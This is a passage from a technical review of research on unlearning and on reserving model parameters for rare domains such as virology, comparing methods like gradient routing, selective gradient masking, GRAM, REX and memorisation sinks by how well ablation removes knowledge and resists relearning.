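Facts in a subject with millions of documents are more closely connected than those in a list of 100 capitals, so a model may be able to infer facts it can no longer recall. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts can substantially undermine unlearning, even when the model's confidence in them is low. If a model could infer a fact from any one of five others, and unlearning removed each of the six independently with probability 0.9, the chance of removing all six would be only 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

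Shah and colleagues tested whether such connections protect facts in two whole domains, Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They linked entities that appear together in the source text and scored questions by how many well-connected entities they mention. Before unlearning, the four models recalled more when answering high-scoring questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation was weaker but still positive after unlearning with a method that trains the model to give generic answers, and negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, after unlearning with gradient ascent.

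They suggest that well-connected facts share parameters, so gradient ascent on many related facts changes the same parameters repeatedly. A dense domain could then be easier to disrupt than an isolated fact, contrary to the argument from inference. The evidence for this mechanism is weak. When they reworded questions to raise or lower the questions' scores, recall changed in the predicted direction. But among the questions chosen for this test, recall after gradient ascent and before rewording was 0.37 for the high-scoring ones and only 0.13 for the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation implies. Naming more entities in a question also changes the hints it gives, not just how connected the fact is.

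Disrupting a domain can also remove knowledge outside it. *DUSK* (2026) built documents that mix facts found only in the forget set with facts that other documents share. Nine methods had trouble separating the two, either deleting shared facts or leaving behind facts found only in the forget set. Virology would pose this problem constantly because it shares so much with medicine.

The best evidence about domains comes from *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which was biology. The models differed in how many training steps, from none to all, used Shilov and colleagues' method of steering a subject into reserved units. The more steps the method was used for, the less the model's internal states for biology overlapped with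 those for other subjects. They then applied three standard unlearning methods without specifying which units were reserved.

For the same increase in biology loss, two of the unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the least entangled models as in the ordinary model. These were gradient ascent with extra weight on confident predictions and RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for unwanted text in random directions. The third method, which moves the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, did only about 1.3 times as much damage in the ordinary model as in the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. The training method could have changed other properties of the models too, but neither the text nor the unlearning methods can explain the differences.

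Biology had the same share of the text in all six models, so domain share alone can't predict how much damage unlearning will do. In many experiments, though not all, text that a model saw only a few times is easier to suppress, and this may be mainly because the model learned it weakly. Atypical text such as a random string can take longer to unlearn, but unlearning it does less harm to the rest of the model. Virology as a whole is rare mainly in its share of the text, and that kind of rarity gives the least reason to expect easy unlearning. Its obscure facts may be easy to suppress, but its central ones appear often and are closely tied to medicine.

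## Reserving parameters for a labelled domain

A developer who labels virology text before training can choose which parameters will learn from it. The model's knowledge of virology is then stored in known parameters, and the developer can remove it just by setting them to zero. Experiments with this approach mostly show what training can produce when someone intervenes, but some of their comparisons also bear on models trained in the ordinary way.

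### Blocking part of the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique on which the other methods build. The network makes its predictions as usual. During the calculation of the gradient, a mask then weakens or blocks the part that flows back through chosen units, and the choice depends on the text. In the simplest form, a layer with activations *a* passes on

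*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where *m* is 1 for some neurons and 0 for others, and stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the mask never changes a prediction, only what the network learns from it. If *m* is 1 for a few reserved neurons and 0 for the rest, a token about viruses can change what the reserved neurons respond to but not what the layer's other neurons respond to.

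In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. When they trained it on only five of the ten digits, its compressed form still held enough information to rebuild the other five with little error, so the features it had learned for one group also served the other. Ordinary training does not encourage the network to separate the two groups, but adding gradient routing and a penalty on large values gave each group its own 16 numbers. A decoder given only the half reserved for the digits 5 to 9 then produced almost the same picture for every image of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

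For virology, the team trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the gradients of 20 chosen tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The model was evidently using the neurons for ordinary text too, so they were not specific to virology.

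The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web pages, then tried to restore virology with 20 steps on two virology documents. After that, the loss on virology was still 0.18 higher than before ablation, while the loss on web pages was only 0.03 higher. Excluding the 20 chosen tokens, the virology increase was 0.17, so the effect extended well beyond those tokens. This is evidence of some separation, but it appeared only after the repair.

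### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the procedure in two ways. The first change stops updates that the earlier mask let through. Blocking the gradient through a neuron's activation doesn't set the activation to zero, so a virology token still changes the output weights of every active neuron. Selective gradient masking instead computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected parameters to zero just before the optimizer uses them.

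The second change trains the model to manage without its reserved units. Each block has a few reserved neurons and attention heads, and all the other parameters are general. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text, as here for biology:

| Label | Units active during prediction | Parameters the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved only |
| Not biology | General only | General only |
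| No label | All | All |

The model predicts text labelled "biology" using all its parameters, including those that encode general English, but training on this text updates only the reserved parameters. For text labelled "not biology", the reserved units are set to zero, so the model predicts it using only the general parameters. Unlabelled text is trained on in the ordinary way. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

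Shilov and colleagues tested reserving parameters for biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every block. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A random 10% of the other articles were labelled "not biology", and the rest had no label. About 87% of the training text was therefore unlabelled, and training on it could use and update the reserved units.

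They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives a compute penalty for each method after ablation. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

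| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because more general text replaced what they removed. Repeating the experiment with military history as the unwanted subject gave similar results.

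The results for neighbouring subjects are the most relevant to whether domains share capacity. The model lost much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry with masking than with the weak filter, although in both cases the general parameters were not trained on labelled biology articles. Masking makes training less efficient overall, which explains part of the difference. The rest is probably because unlabelled medical text also trained the reserved units, so ablating them removed some medical knowledge along with the biology.

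Shilov and colleagues next measured how quickly further training could restore the lost biology knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss reached that of an ordinary model. After unlearning with RMU, this took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. After selective gradient masking, it took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the training corpus. Models trained on weakly and strictly filtered data took 325 and 350 steps, respectively.

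Biology is very hard to recover after ablation, mainly because the masked model never acquired most of the knowledge that ablation appears to remove, rather than because the reserved units stored it cleanly. Before ablation, with all its units on, the model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. The reserved units made up about 1.6% of the neurons and 3.1% of the heads, and they could not learn biology well when no other parameter could adapt to it.

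A less restrictive version did better. It reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP output weights, which ablation leaves in place. The penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after. Several settings changed at once, so it is unclear which change helped. The result suggests that a model can learn most of a subject and still lose most of it through ablation, provided that text on the subject can update some shared parameters during training.

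In the six models of Wybitul and colleagues, longer masking left biology less entangled, so ordinary training leaves it more entangled than it has to be.

Biology is also not very rare on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues write that its share "likely exceeds real-world frequencies". The earlier estimate for severely harmful text, about 0.03% of documents, is less than a hundredth of that share.

### Absorption

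Labels for a corpus of trillions of tokens are never complete. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model trains on the whole paper. Cloud and colleagues noticed that gradient routing works better than filtering when labels are missing, and proposed an explanation they call absorption.

1. Labelled text trains features in the reserved units that are useful for the wider subject.
2. Those units are also active on unlabelled text about the subject, so they help to predict it.
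3. The prediction error on that text is then smaller, and the other parameters have less reason to learn the same thing.

The third step follows from the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. If the reserved units raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so all the parameters that contribute to that token's score receive a smaller gradient through it.

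In one demonstration, the team trained a model with 303 million parameters and sent the gradients for the token "California" to one dimension of its internal state. After training, the tokens most aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. In another demonstration, the team trained small models on children's stories and treated those that mention trees or forests, a fifth of the total, as unwanted. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the models' ability on unwanted stories than filtering did, though it also made the models somewhat worse on the other stories.

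A design called DEMix gave the opposite result. It has one expert for unwanted text and another for everything else, and only one is active at a time. Unlabelled forest stories therefore went to the expert for ordinary text, and ablating the expert for unwanted text removed the subject only when every forest story was labelled. This fits the second step, which requires the reserved units to be active on unlabelled text.

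Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted domain, then measured the gradients from new stories without any masking. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English stories did. In the general parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. Other tests showed that the general parameters had learned little Spanish, so the size of a gradient probably doesn't capture everything about what a model learns from it.

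Absorption gives some support to the dedication argument, because once certain units handle a subject, later text on that subject tends to train them further, even without a label. But ordinary training doesn't start this process in chosen units or train the rest of the model to work without them.

### How much leaks into the general parameters

To put a number on what escapes, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage as

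leakage = *N*(equivalent) / *N*(unlabelled)

Leakage is *N*(equivalent) divided by *N*(unlabelled). *N*(unlabelled) is the number of unwanted tokens that lacked a label. *N*(equivalent) is the number of unwanted tokens that would bring an ordinary model, trained on the same English text, to the same loss on Spanish as the model being tested. Filtering has a leakage of 1 because every missed token counts in full. For a masked model with 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007.

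The team repeated the measurement on models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Reserved neurons per block | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 64 of 512 | Highest |
| 18 million | 64 of 1,024 | Lower |
| 34 million | 64 of 1,536 | Lower still |
| 64 million | 64 of 2,048 | 0.005 to 0.02, with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled |

Leakage fell as models grew, even though the reserved part became a smaller fraction of the network. If that trend continues, larger models would tolerate more labelling mistakes. Filtering, by contrast, may need to become more accurate as models grow, because roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

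These figures are hard to apply to virology. Spanish was the larger domain in this corpus, at about 61% of the tokens, and it shares far less vocabulary with the rest of the text than virology does. The leakage tests also used losses without recalibration, so they may underestimate how well the ablated models can still predict Spanish, and therefore underestimate leakage.

### Modules for four rare domains

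Roland and colleagues came closer to realistic proportions with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which combine a core with switchable modules. In the main experiment, the model had 800 million parameters, and each module was a tenth as wide as the core. There was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The core's data included general scientific papers in the same format, so that learning the format would not count as a module's contribution.

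On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from this text, while the rest of the model learns from it only half the time. On general text, usually only the core is active, but one time in five a random module is also active and learns from the text. This makes the core's performance less sensitive to which modules are active.

The results are in compute ratios, which convert a loss into an amount of training. For each domain, Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model after *s* training steps:

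*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s₀*)^(−*α*)

They use the curve to find the step at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss, then divide that step by the one for the ordinary model's final loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. This scale makes small differences in loss look large. If *α* were 0.1 and *s₀* were negligible, a loss 5% above the final value would give a ratio of 1.05^(−10), or 0.61.

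By this measure, GRAM came close to separately trained filtered models on general text, the domain whose module was on, and the domains whose modules were off. One GRAM training run covered five combinations of domains, which took five runs with filtering. Training small adapters after the core was trained worked about as well, so a domain does not have to be present from the start to fit into its own small set of parameters.

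Fine-tuning also restored the removed topics to a similar degree with GRAM and with filtering. In a smaller experiment with stories on four reserved topics, brief fine-tuning on the removed topics raised their compute ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any of its production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be".

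Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. Larger models had lower compute ratios on removed domains with both GRAM and filtering, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. They suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by getting better at general English, which the core learns anyway, while more of a large model's improvement comes from knowledge specific to virology. If so, the separable part of a domain grows with scale.

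The domains were also less rare in training than in the corpus. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the team sampled virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics at three times their share of the corpus, and Lisp at four times. Virology therefore made up roughly 0.75% of the text used to train the model.

Roland and colleagues later traced the need for extra sampling to how their code grouped text into updates. In one run with 200 million parameters and no extra sampling, a corrected procedure raised the ratio on domains with active modules from 0.75 to 1.11. An ordinary model scored 0.76 with the old grouping and 1.00 with the new one, so the old grouping hurt rare domains even without modules. They now believe the natural sampling rate would be enough, but most of their results come from domains they had made more common.

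### Why equal-sized experts fail

DEMix also gives each domain its own expert, but its experts are all the same size and it has no core MLP that is active for every text. On the story dataset, where the reserved topics are a small part of the text, DEMix reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on topics it was supposed to keep and 0.25 on general stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for GRAM.

Roland and colleagues explain that each expert has to learn the basics of English again, and an expert for a rare topic has too little text to do that. Even the units a developer reserves for a rare domain can hold only what that domain adds to a shared base.

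### How much of a domain a module holds

The loss on individual tokens indicates what that addition is. Roland and colleagues compared the model's loss on each token with an ordinary model's, using a sentence about how a herpes virus stays dormant. With the virology module off, the loss rose sharply on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on grammatical words. With the module on, the loss was close to the ordinary model's. The pattern was the same for a sentence on nuclear physics, with the largest increases on words such as "fission" and "scission".

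So the core can handle most of the words in a virology paper, and the module mainly supplies the specialised ones. A filtered model that had never seen virology showed the same pattern, which means much of the sharing comes from the content of the text rather than from GRAM. However, the sentences were chosen as illustrations, and a model that predicts a word such as "viral" badly may lack either the vocabulary or the facts.

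In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, the loss rose moderately across many biology tokens, and a few extreme values did not appear to cause the increase. That model's general parameters were not trained on any labelled biology text, while GRAM's core was trained on half of the virology text. The amount of a domain that ablation removes therefore depends partly on how strictly the developer kept the core from learning it.

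Roland and colleagues varied this directly on the story dataset. A filtered model, which never saw a topic, had a compute ratio of 0.78 on that topic.

| How often topic text updated the core | Ratio with the topic's module on | Ratio with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The second row is the GRAM setup closest to ordinary training. The module was active and learning whenever the topic came up, yet the core still learned enough about the topic to do better than the filtered model with the module turned off. Spare capacity alone did not keep the topic out of shared parameters. The module did store some knowledge of the topic, since turning it off lowered the ratio by 0.15, but most other text never passed through it, which is an advantage ordinary neurons lack.

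### Training with half the labels

In a further test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat all unlabelled text as general, while GRAM used and updated the core and every module together on that text. With all four modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

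Absorption would explain this, but the team has not tested it directly in GRAM. If it is the cause, the result is better evidence about natural storage than the fully labelled runs are. Half of the virology text could update any part of the model, and much of what the model learned from it apparently still ended up in the virology module. However, training on the other half had already marked that module out for virology, which never happens in ordinary training.

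The missing labels were also spread at random. A real classifier misses certain kinds of document, such as those in languages it handles poorly, so the module may learn few features from the labelled text that suit the missed documents. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes random label noise from systematic blind spots.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

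All these methods require training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues published REX (relocating into removable experts), a four-step method that starts from an already trained mixture-of-experts model.

1. Copy the eight experts per layer that hazardous text favours, and weaken the originals, as described earlier.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Gradients from hazardous text reach only the copies, gradients from general text reach only the original experts, and extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
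3. Delete the copies.
4. Clean up what remains with a light version of RMU.

The team tried this on three open models. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After step 2, copies in place | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Copies deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
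| Copies deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup of the original model only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise a 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5, from 80.8% when the copies are put back into the cleaned model to 32.4% without them. They conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge. But deleting the copies before any cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points on Qwen3.5, 15.1 on Intern-S2 and 6.0 on Gemma 4. The cleanup lowered it by another 30.5 to 36.6 points, so the rest of the model still held much of the knowledge.

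Another possible explanation for the high score with the copies back in place is that they restore access to knowledge stored elsewhere, without containing most of it. The cleanup scrambles experts in three early layers. Once the copies return, the router sends most hazardous text to them, so that text largely avoids the scrambled experts.

The smaller drop on Qwen3.5 indicates that ordinary training had already concentrated some hazardous biology in certain experts. Training left the copies fixed in that experiment, so apart from a little added noise they contained only what eight of the 256 experts in each layer already held. Deleting them removed a third of the model's score above chance. In a check on Intern-S2, deleting eight random original experts per layer instead lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. The measurement isn't clean, because step 1 had halved the strength of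 the originals and step 2 had trained the other experts on general text.

Relocation also moved a good deal of harmless biology into those experts, so they were not reserved for hazardous biology either. After deletion and cleanup, Qwen3.5's score on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Intern-S2's biology and health score fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, but only to 85.8% with cleanup alone. Hazardous text was also common in step 2, making up 60% of the training tokens for these two models and 75% for Gemma 4.

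Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material.

| WMDP biology score after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup only | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, copies put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

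They highlight the last row, which applies to a developer who keeps the copies, finishes training and deletes them before release. The middle row applies to someone who downloads the released model and fine-tunes it. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before cleanup, 62.9% and 64.3%, although the fine-tuning data had no life-science material. The cleanup had only suppressed their life-science knowledge, while the effect of deleting the copies lasted. Qwen3.5's lasting drop from the original model was therefore about 20 points.

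## Reserving parameters for each source or topic

The modules described so far serve a few domains that a developer names in advance. Other designs give every document, source or topic its own small set of parameters. These designs are mainly meant to address privacy and copyright or to run models on small devices, but they also test the idea that models lose rare material because training on other text overwrites it. If that is right, rare material should collect in parameters that other text seldom changes.

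### Why strict separation failed

In their work on memorisation sinks, Ghosal and colleagues first tried the most direct approach, on the repeated children's stories they had used to study entanglement. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorisation group and a general group. Repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and stories that appeared once updated only the general neurons. All the neurons stayed active on all the text.

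The model's general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model learned slowly and predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model, even with no neurons ablated. Ablating the memorisation neurons made these predictions even worse, by an amount that grew during training.

The second problem comes from co-adaptation, in which neurons that learn from different text still become dependent on one another. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary token is 1, and the memorisation neurons happen to contribute 0.3. Training then adjusts the general neurons until they supply the other 0.7. Deleting the memorisation neurons reduces the output to 0.7, even though those neurons never learned anything from that token.

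Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear network that sees the memorised example once and then takes *N* steps of size *γ* on other text. After ablation, its output on an input *x* differs from that of a network that never saw the example by at least

*Nγ*(1 − *γ*)^*N* *c*²|*x*|

where *c* is the smallest similarity between any two inputs. They take this to mean that the damage grows with training. The bound itself grows for only about 1/*γ* steps and then shrinks, so it doesn't guarantee that the damage keeps growing.

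Co-adaptation may also explain why Cloud and colleagues' virology ablation so badly hurt the model's performance on ordinary web pages until they briefly retrained it. Selective gradient masking guards against co-adaptation by switching off the reserved units on text labelled as general.

### Fixed neurons for each sequence

Memorisation sinks work like the example-tied dropout that Maini and colleagues used on image classifiers. In the main small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared and always on, and the other 30% are sinks. A story's identifier switches on the same 30% of the sinks each time the story appears. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, about 2,870 would be shared and 1,230 would be sinks, and each story would use about 370 of the sinks. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

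Every active neuron learns from every story, so nothing forces the memorised wording into the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues argue that interference does the sorting. Every other story changes the shared neurons, but only 30% of them change a given sink. In a simplified model, *m* training steps on other text lower the score of a memorised token by at least

*γmεq*

where *ε* is the smallest overlap between the activations for the memorised text and those for other text, and *q* is a lower limit on the probabilities the model assigns. A sink goes through only a fraction of those *m* steps. What many stories have in common gets reinforcement from all of them, so it can build up in the shared neurons. Text with no overlap at all causes no forgetting in this model, which suggests that sinks matter less for random strings than for ordinary prose.

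The team repeated a single story every 40 steps to observe the forgetting. In ordinary training, the loss on the story fell at each exposure and rose again in between, much as it did for the invented facts about Mars. With sinks, the swings were smaller later in training and the loss stayed lower.

After the team deleted the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so about a third of the effect of memorisation remained in the shared neurons.

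The larger experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from the web, and 5,000 repeated children's stories served as an under-represented domain. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Dropping the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did.

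So the sinks stored much of the exact wording, while the ability to predict children's stories stayed in the shared neurons. That split would suit a developer worried about copyright, but not one who wants to remove a model's general knowledge of virology.

The method also depends on consistent identifiers. It tolerated wrong identifiers on up to 10% of the repetitions but was much less effective at 50%. In the larger runs, the identifier is a hash of the document's tokens, so a lightly edited copy would normally count as a new document. Ghosal and colleagues note on the project's website that they mainly tested removing all the sinks at once, rather than just one document's sinks.

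### Six million sources

In June 2026, the same team studied selective removal in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia for seven passes, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer had a backbone of 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each article used 100 of these sinks, picked by a random number generator seeded with the article's title.

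The overlap ratio is 100/8,000, or about 0.013, so two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per layer. About 75,000 articles share each sink, and only the combination of 100 sinks is specific to one article.

When someone enters a prompt, the system finds the article with the most similar text and switches on that article's sinks. To unlearn an article, the operator blocks its combination of sinks, and the system uses the next closest article's sinks instead. The team tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and scored the answers by the truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, adjusted for length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1, and compared the results with those of a model retrained without the article.

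| Kind of fact | Retrained without the article | Article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|
| Only in this article, and not inferable from others | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Only in this article, but inferable from others | Kept | Kept |
| In several articles | Kept | Kept |

The retrained model's answers define the first two categories, so only the last column in those rows is a finding. That finding is still good for such small sources. When applied to an ordinary model, gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts in related articles about as fast as they damaged facts in the target article.

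The method is designed to keep facts that occur in several articles, so blocking one virology paper would leave any facts that other papers repeat. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether blocking every article that contains a fact would remove it, and it might not, because the backbone learned from all of those articles.

Blocking a combination also leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights, the code and the article's title could switch the sinks back on, which matters if the developer releases the model openly. The paper mentions a permanent alternative, setting the article's sinks to zero, but the experiments don't use it. The side effects should be small for one article, but removing 100 articles this way would leave only about (1 − 0.0125)^100, or 28%, of the sinks intact. Small sources can therefore be switched off separately without having dedicated capacity in the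 sense of this report.

### A whole topic as one source

A source can also be a topic. For a second model, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and added the seven Harry Potter books as another cluster. The books contain about a million words, so one pass over them would make up roughly 0.04% of the 3.8 billion training tokens, close to the earlier estimate for severely harmful text.

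With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one trained without the books, both in its loss on the books' text and in its performance on 200 questions about them. Prompts optimised to extract passages worked no better on it than on the model trained without the books. When both models were then fine-tuned on part of the books and tested on the rest, they learned at about the same rate. The same fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

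This is strong evidence that a rare topic can have removable parameters when they are reserved for it during training. But the books are full of invented names and places, so they probably overlap less with other text than virology does. The topic also has to be treated as a separate source from the start of training, and handling removal requests that don't match a source remains an open problem.

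### Memory blocks for clusters of web pages

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple wanted small models that could look up rare knowledge when needed. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026) combines a small "anchor" model, which is always on, with a large bank of memory blocks. Each block is a set of extra MLP neurons spread over the anchor's layers.

The system groups 3.2 billion web documents into clusters, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The first level has 16 clusters, and each cluster splits into 16 at the next level, giving 256, 4,096 and 65,536 clusters at the other three levels. Every cluster can have its own block of parameters. To find a document's blocks, the system picks the closest of 16 clusters at each level, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 65,536.

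The main models have blocks only at the first three levels. For each document, the 1.4-billion-parameter anchor fetches one block per level, with 768, 256 and 16 neurons per layer. The three blocks together have 153 million of the bank's 21.1 billion parameters. A third-level cluster holds about 0.024% of the documents on average, so its block is used for a domain about as rare as severely harmful text.

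Training updates only the blocks it fetches, so about one sequence in 4,096 updates a given third-level block, and those sequences are on similar subjects. Pouransari and colleagues expect this to protect rare facts from being overwritten.

### The atomic-number test

Chemical elements make a convenient test because each question has one keyword, whose frequency in the training text is easy to count. The team asked for the atomic numbers of all 118 elements and sorted the elements into five groups by frequency. For the rarest group, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17% right and the model with memories got 83%. Each group had about 24 elements, so the number of correct answers rose from roughly 4 to 20.

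In another test, the team blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank of a 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy on all the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so the blocked part was necessary for most of the correct answers. But that part has nearly 800 million parameters, about twice as many as the anchor, and the team did not report what else the model lost.

Two printed examples suggest that facts aren't always stored at the level one might expect. The 1.4-billion-parameter model correctly gave fermium's atomic number, 100, when it had the right first-level block, even if the blocks at the other levels were wrong. With wrong blocks at every level, it output 92, uranium's number. To identify *Panthera pardus* as the leopard, the model also needed the right second-level block; without it, the output was "lion".

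A more systematic test used a 160-million-parameter anchor with blocks only at the fourth level. On a set of easy science questions, the anchor alone scored 55.5%, and adding the right block raised this to 60.9%. Averaged over all 16 blocks in the same third-level cluster, the score was 55.8%, so blocks for closely related clusters added almost nothing on average.

### Interference or lack of room

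Pouransari and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's failures on rare elements to interference from unrelated text. But the model with memories also had many more parameters and twice as much training. To separate these effects, they trained a "generic" block, the same size as the fetched blocks, that the model can use for any text. The table gives average scores for the 410-million-parameter anchor on two groups of benchmarks.

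| Model | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.1 trillion tokens | 40.9% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary, 2.2 trillion tokens | 41.1% | 53.2% |
| With memories, using the generic block | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| With memories, using fetched blocks | 45.9% | 56.1% |

Doubling the ordinary model's training hardly improved its specific knowledge, while fetching the right blocks added 4.1 points over using the generic block. Longer training is therefore not the main explanation for the gain, but the size of the bank could be, since it has about 30 times as many parameters as the anchor. The team did not train an ordinary model with as many parameters as the anchor and bank combined.

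Storage can hardly be the limit for the atomic numbers themselves. Each takes less than 7 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter all 118 would fit in about 400 parameters. The ordinary model must have failed to learn them or forgotten them, either because other text overwrote them or because training favoured more useful content.

Llama 3.2 1B, an open model of similar size, got 96.6% of the atomic numbers right without any memories, and adding them made no difference. So a small model can learn these rare facts in ordinary training, without a reserved block for them. Llama's training data was different, so the comparison doesn't show why it did better.

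In the Wikipedia experiment, Ghosal and colleagues found that their shielded model and an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters recalled facts found in a single article about equally well. If interference destroyed a large share of rare facts in ordinary training, the shielded model should have done clearly better. But it used only 600 of its 8,500 neurons per layer for any article, so shielding may have made up for the smaller number of active neurons. On this evidence, the main benefit of shielding at equal size is that the facts become easier to remove.

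### Groups of experts that form without labels

In all these designs, a fixed rule determines which parameters a document uses. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead has the router of a mixture-of-experts model pick a pool of experts for each document, based on its average scores across the document's tokens. Every token must use experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly during training. Since most documents stay on one subject, experts for related text should end up in the same pools.

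The model has 128 experts per layer, one of which is always on. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores on exam questions in that subject by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With 12.5% of the experts, the drops were 3 and 15 points. A subject's experts in EMO are therefore close to sufficient, in the sense defined at the start of this report. The experiment doesn't show whether they are necessary or specific, because it removed only the other experts.

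Training was stable only when the team balanced the load over many documents, because balancing it over a few documents pushes each one's tokens towards many experts.

### What stays in the shared part

Reserving parameters for rare knowledge does not necessarily remove that knowledge from the shared parameters. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the memories take over rare knowledge and free the anchor for common knowledge, which fits the rise in the common-knowledge score from 53.2% to 55.5%. But with the generic block, the model also scored slightly higher on specific knowledge than the ordinary model with the same amount of training, so the anchor doesn't seem to have lost much rare knowledge. It had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens before the memories were added, and little in the later training would have erased what it had learned.

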